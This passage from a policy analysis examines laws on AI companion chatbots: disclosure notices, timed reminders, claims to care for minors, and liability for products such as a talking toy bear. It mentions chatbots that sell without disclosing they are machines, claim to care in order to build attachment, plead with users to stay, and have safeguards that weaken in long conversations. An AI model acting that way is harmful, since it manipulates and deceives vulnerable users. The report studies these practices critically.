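A notice can have a large effect on people who don't know they are talking to a machine. Xueming Luo and colleagues tested this in a 2019 field experiment with about 6,200 customers of a financial company. Sales calls by an undisclosed chatbot worked as well as those by skilled staff, but when the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. A label can also make a reply less comforting. Yidan Yin and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human ones, but that people felt less heard once they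 learned a reply came from AI.

Most companion users already know that they are talking to a machine, so a reminder gives them no new information. In a 2026 article, the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo warned that reminders could make some lonely people feel worse by reminding them that their only listener isn't human. This is plausible, but no trial seems to have tested it by giving heavy users of companion apps regular reminders for months and comparing them with users who got none.

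Many users would also see few of the timed reminders. The adults whom Sahandi and Banks surveyed spent about 5.5 hours a week with AI companions, or

5.5 × 60 ÷ 7 ≈ 47 minutes a day

Someone who talked for 47 minutes every day would never reach the three-hour mark, or even Connecticut's hourly reminder for minors. The reminders would mostly go to people having unusually long sessions, who may need them most, but dependence can also develop through shorter daily sessions.

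Changing how a chatbot talks seems more likely than a label to reduce attachment. The children in the study by Kim and colleagues felt less close to the transparent chatbot, perhaps more because it made no claims to care than because it explained that AI has no feelings. SB 1119 and S9051B take this approach by restricting chatbots' claims to care about minors.

### Do the duties fall on whoever controls the design?

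For ChatGPT, the new laws place duties on the right party, because OpenAI both designs the product and offers it to the public. They also do so when users write the characters, because SB 243 requires the platform to comply.

The American laws work less well for a toy like Kumma, the talking bear that runs on other companies' models. They place the duties on the toymaker because it offers the chatbot to the child. Connecticut also exempts a model supplier that does not "solely determine" how its model reaches users, so OpenAI would be exempt even if it shared that decision with the toymaker. Holding only the toymaker responsible is reasonable for the bear's persona, which the toymaker chooses, but not for a hidden fault such as safeguards that weaken in long conversations. The EU's new directive deals with such faults better, though only after someone has been hurt, because it lets an injured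 person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the toy.

New York's law, S9051B, also bars companies from using contracts to shift their liability under the law to users. OpenAI has cited its terms of service in its defense in the Raine case, but it could not answer a claim under S9051B that way. The law defines a "responsible party" that includes individuals who control a company's compliance, but it gives that party no specific duties, so it adds little legal risk for engineers and executives.

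The largest gap concerns adults. None of these California, Connecticut or New York laws prohibits a companion app from pleading with an adult to stay when they say goodnight. Some adults in California may still be protected, because the state lets a company skip age checks if it gives everyone the children's protections.
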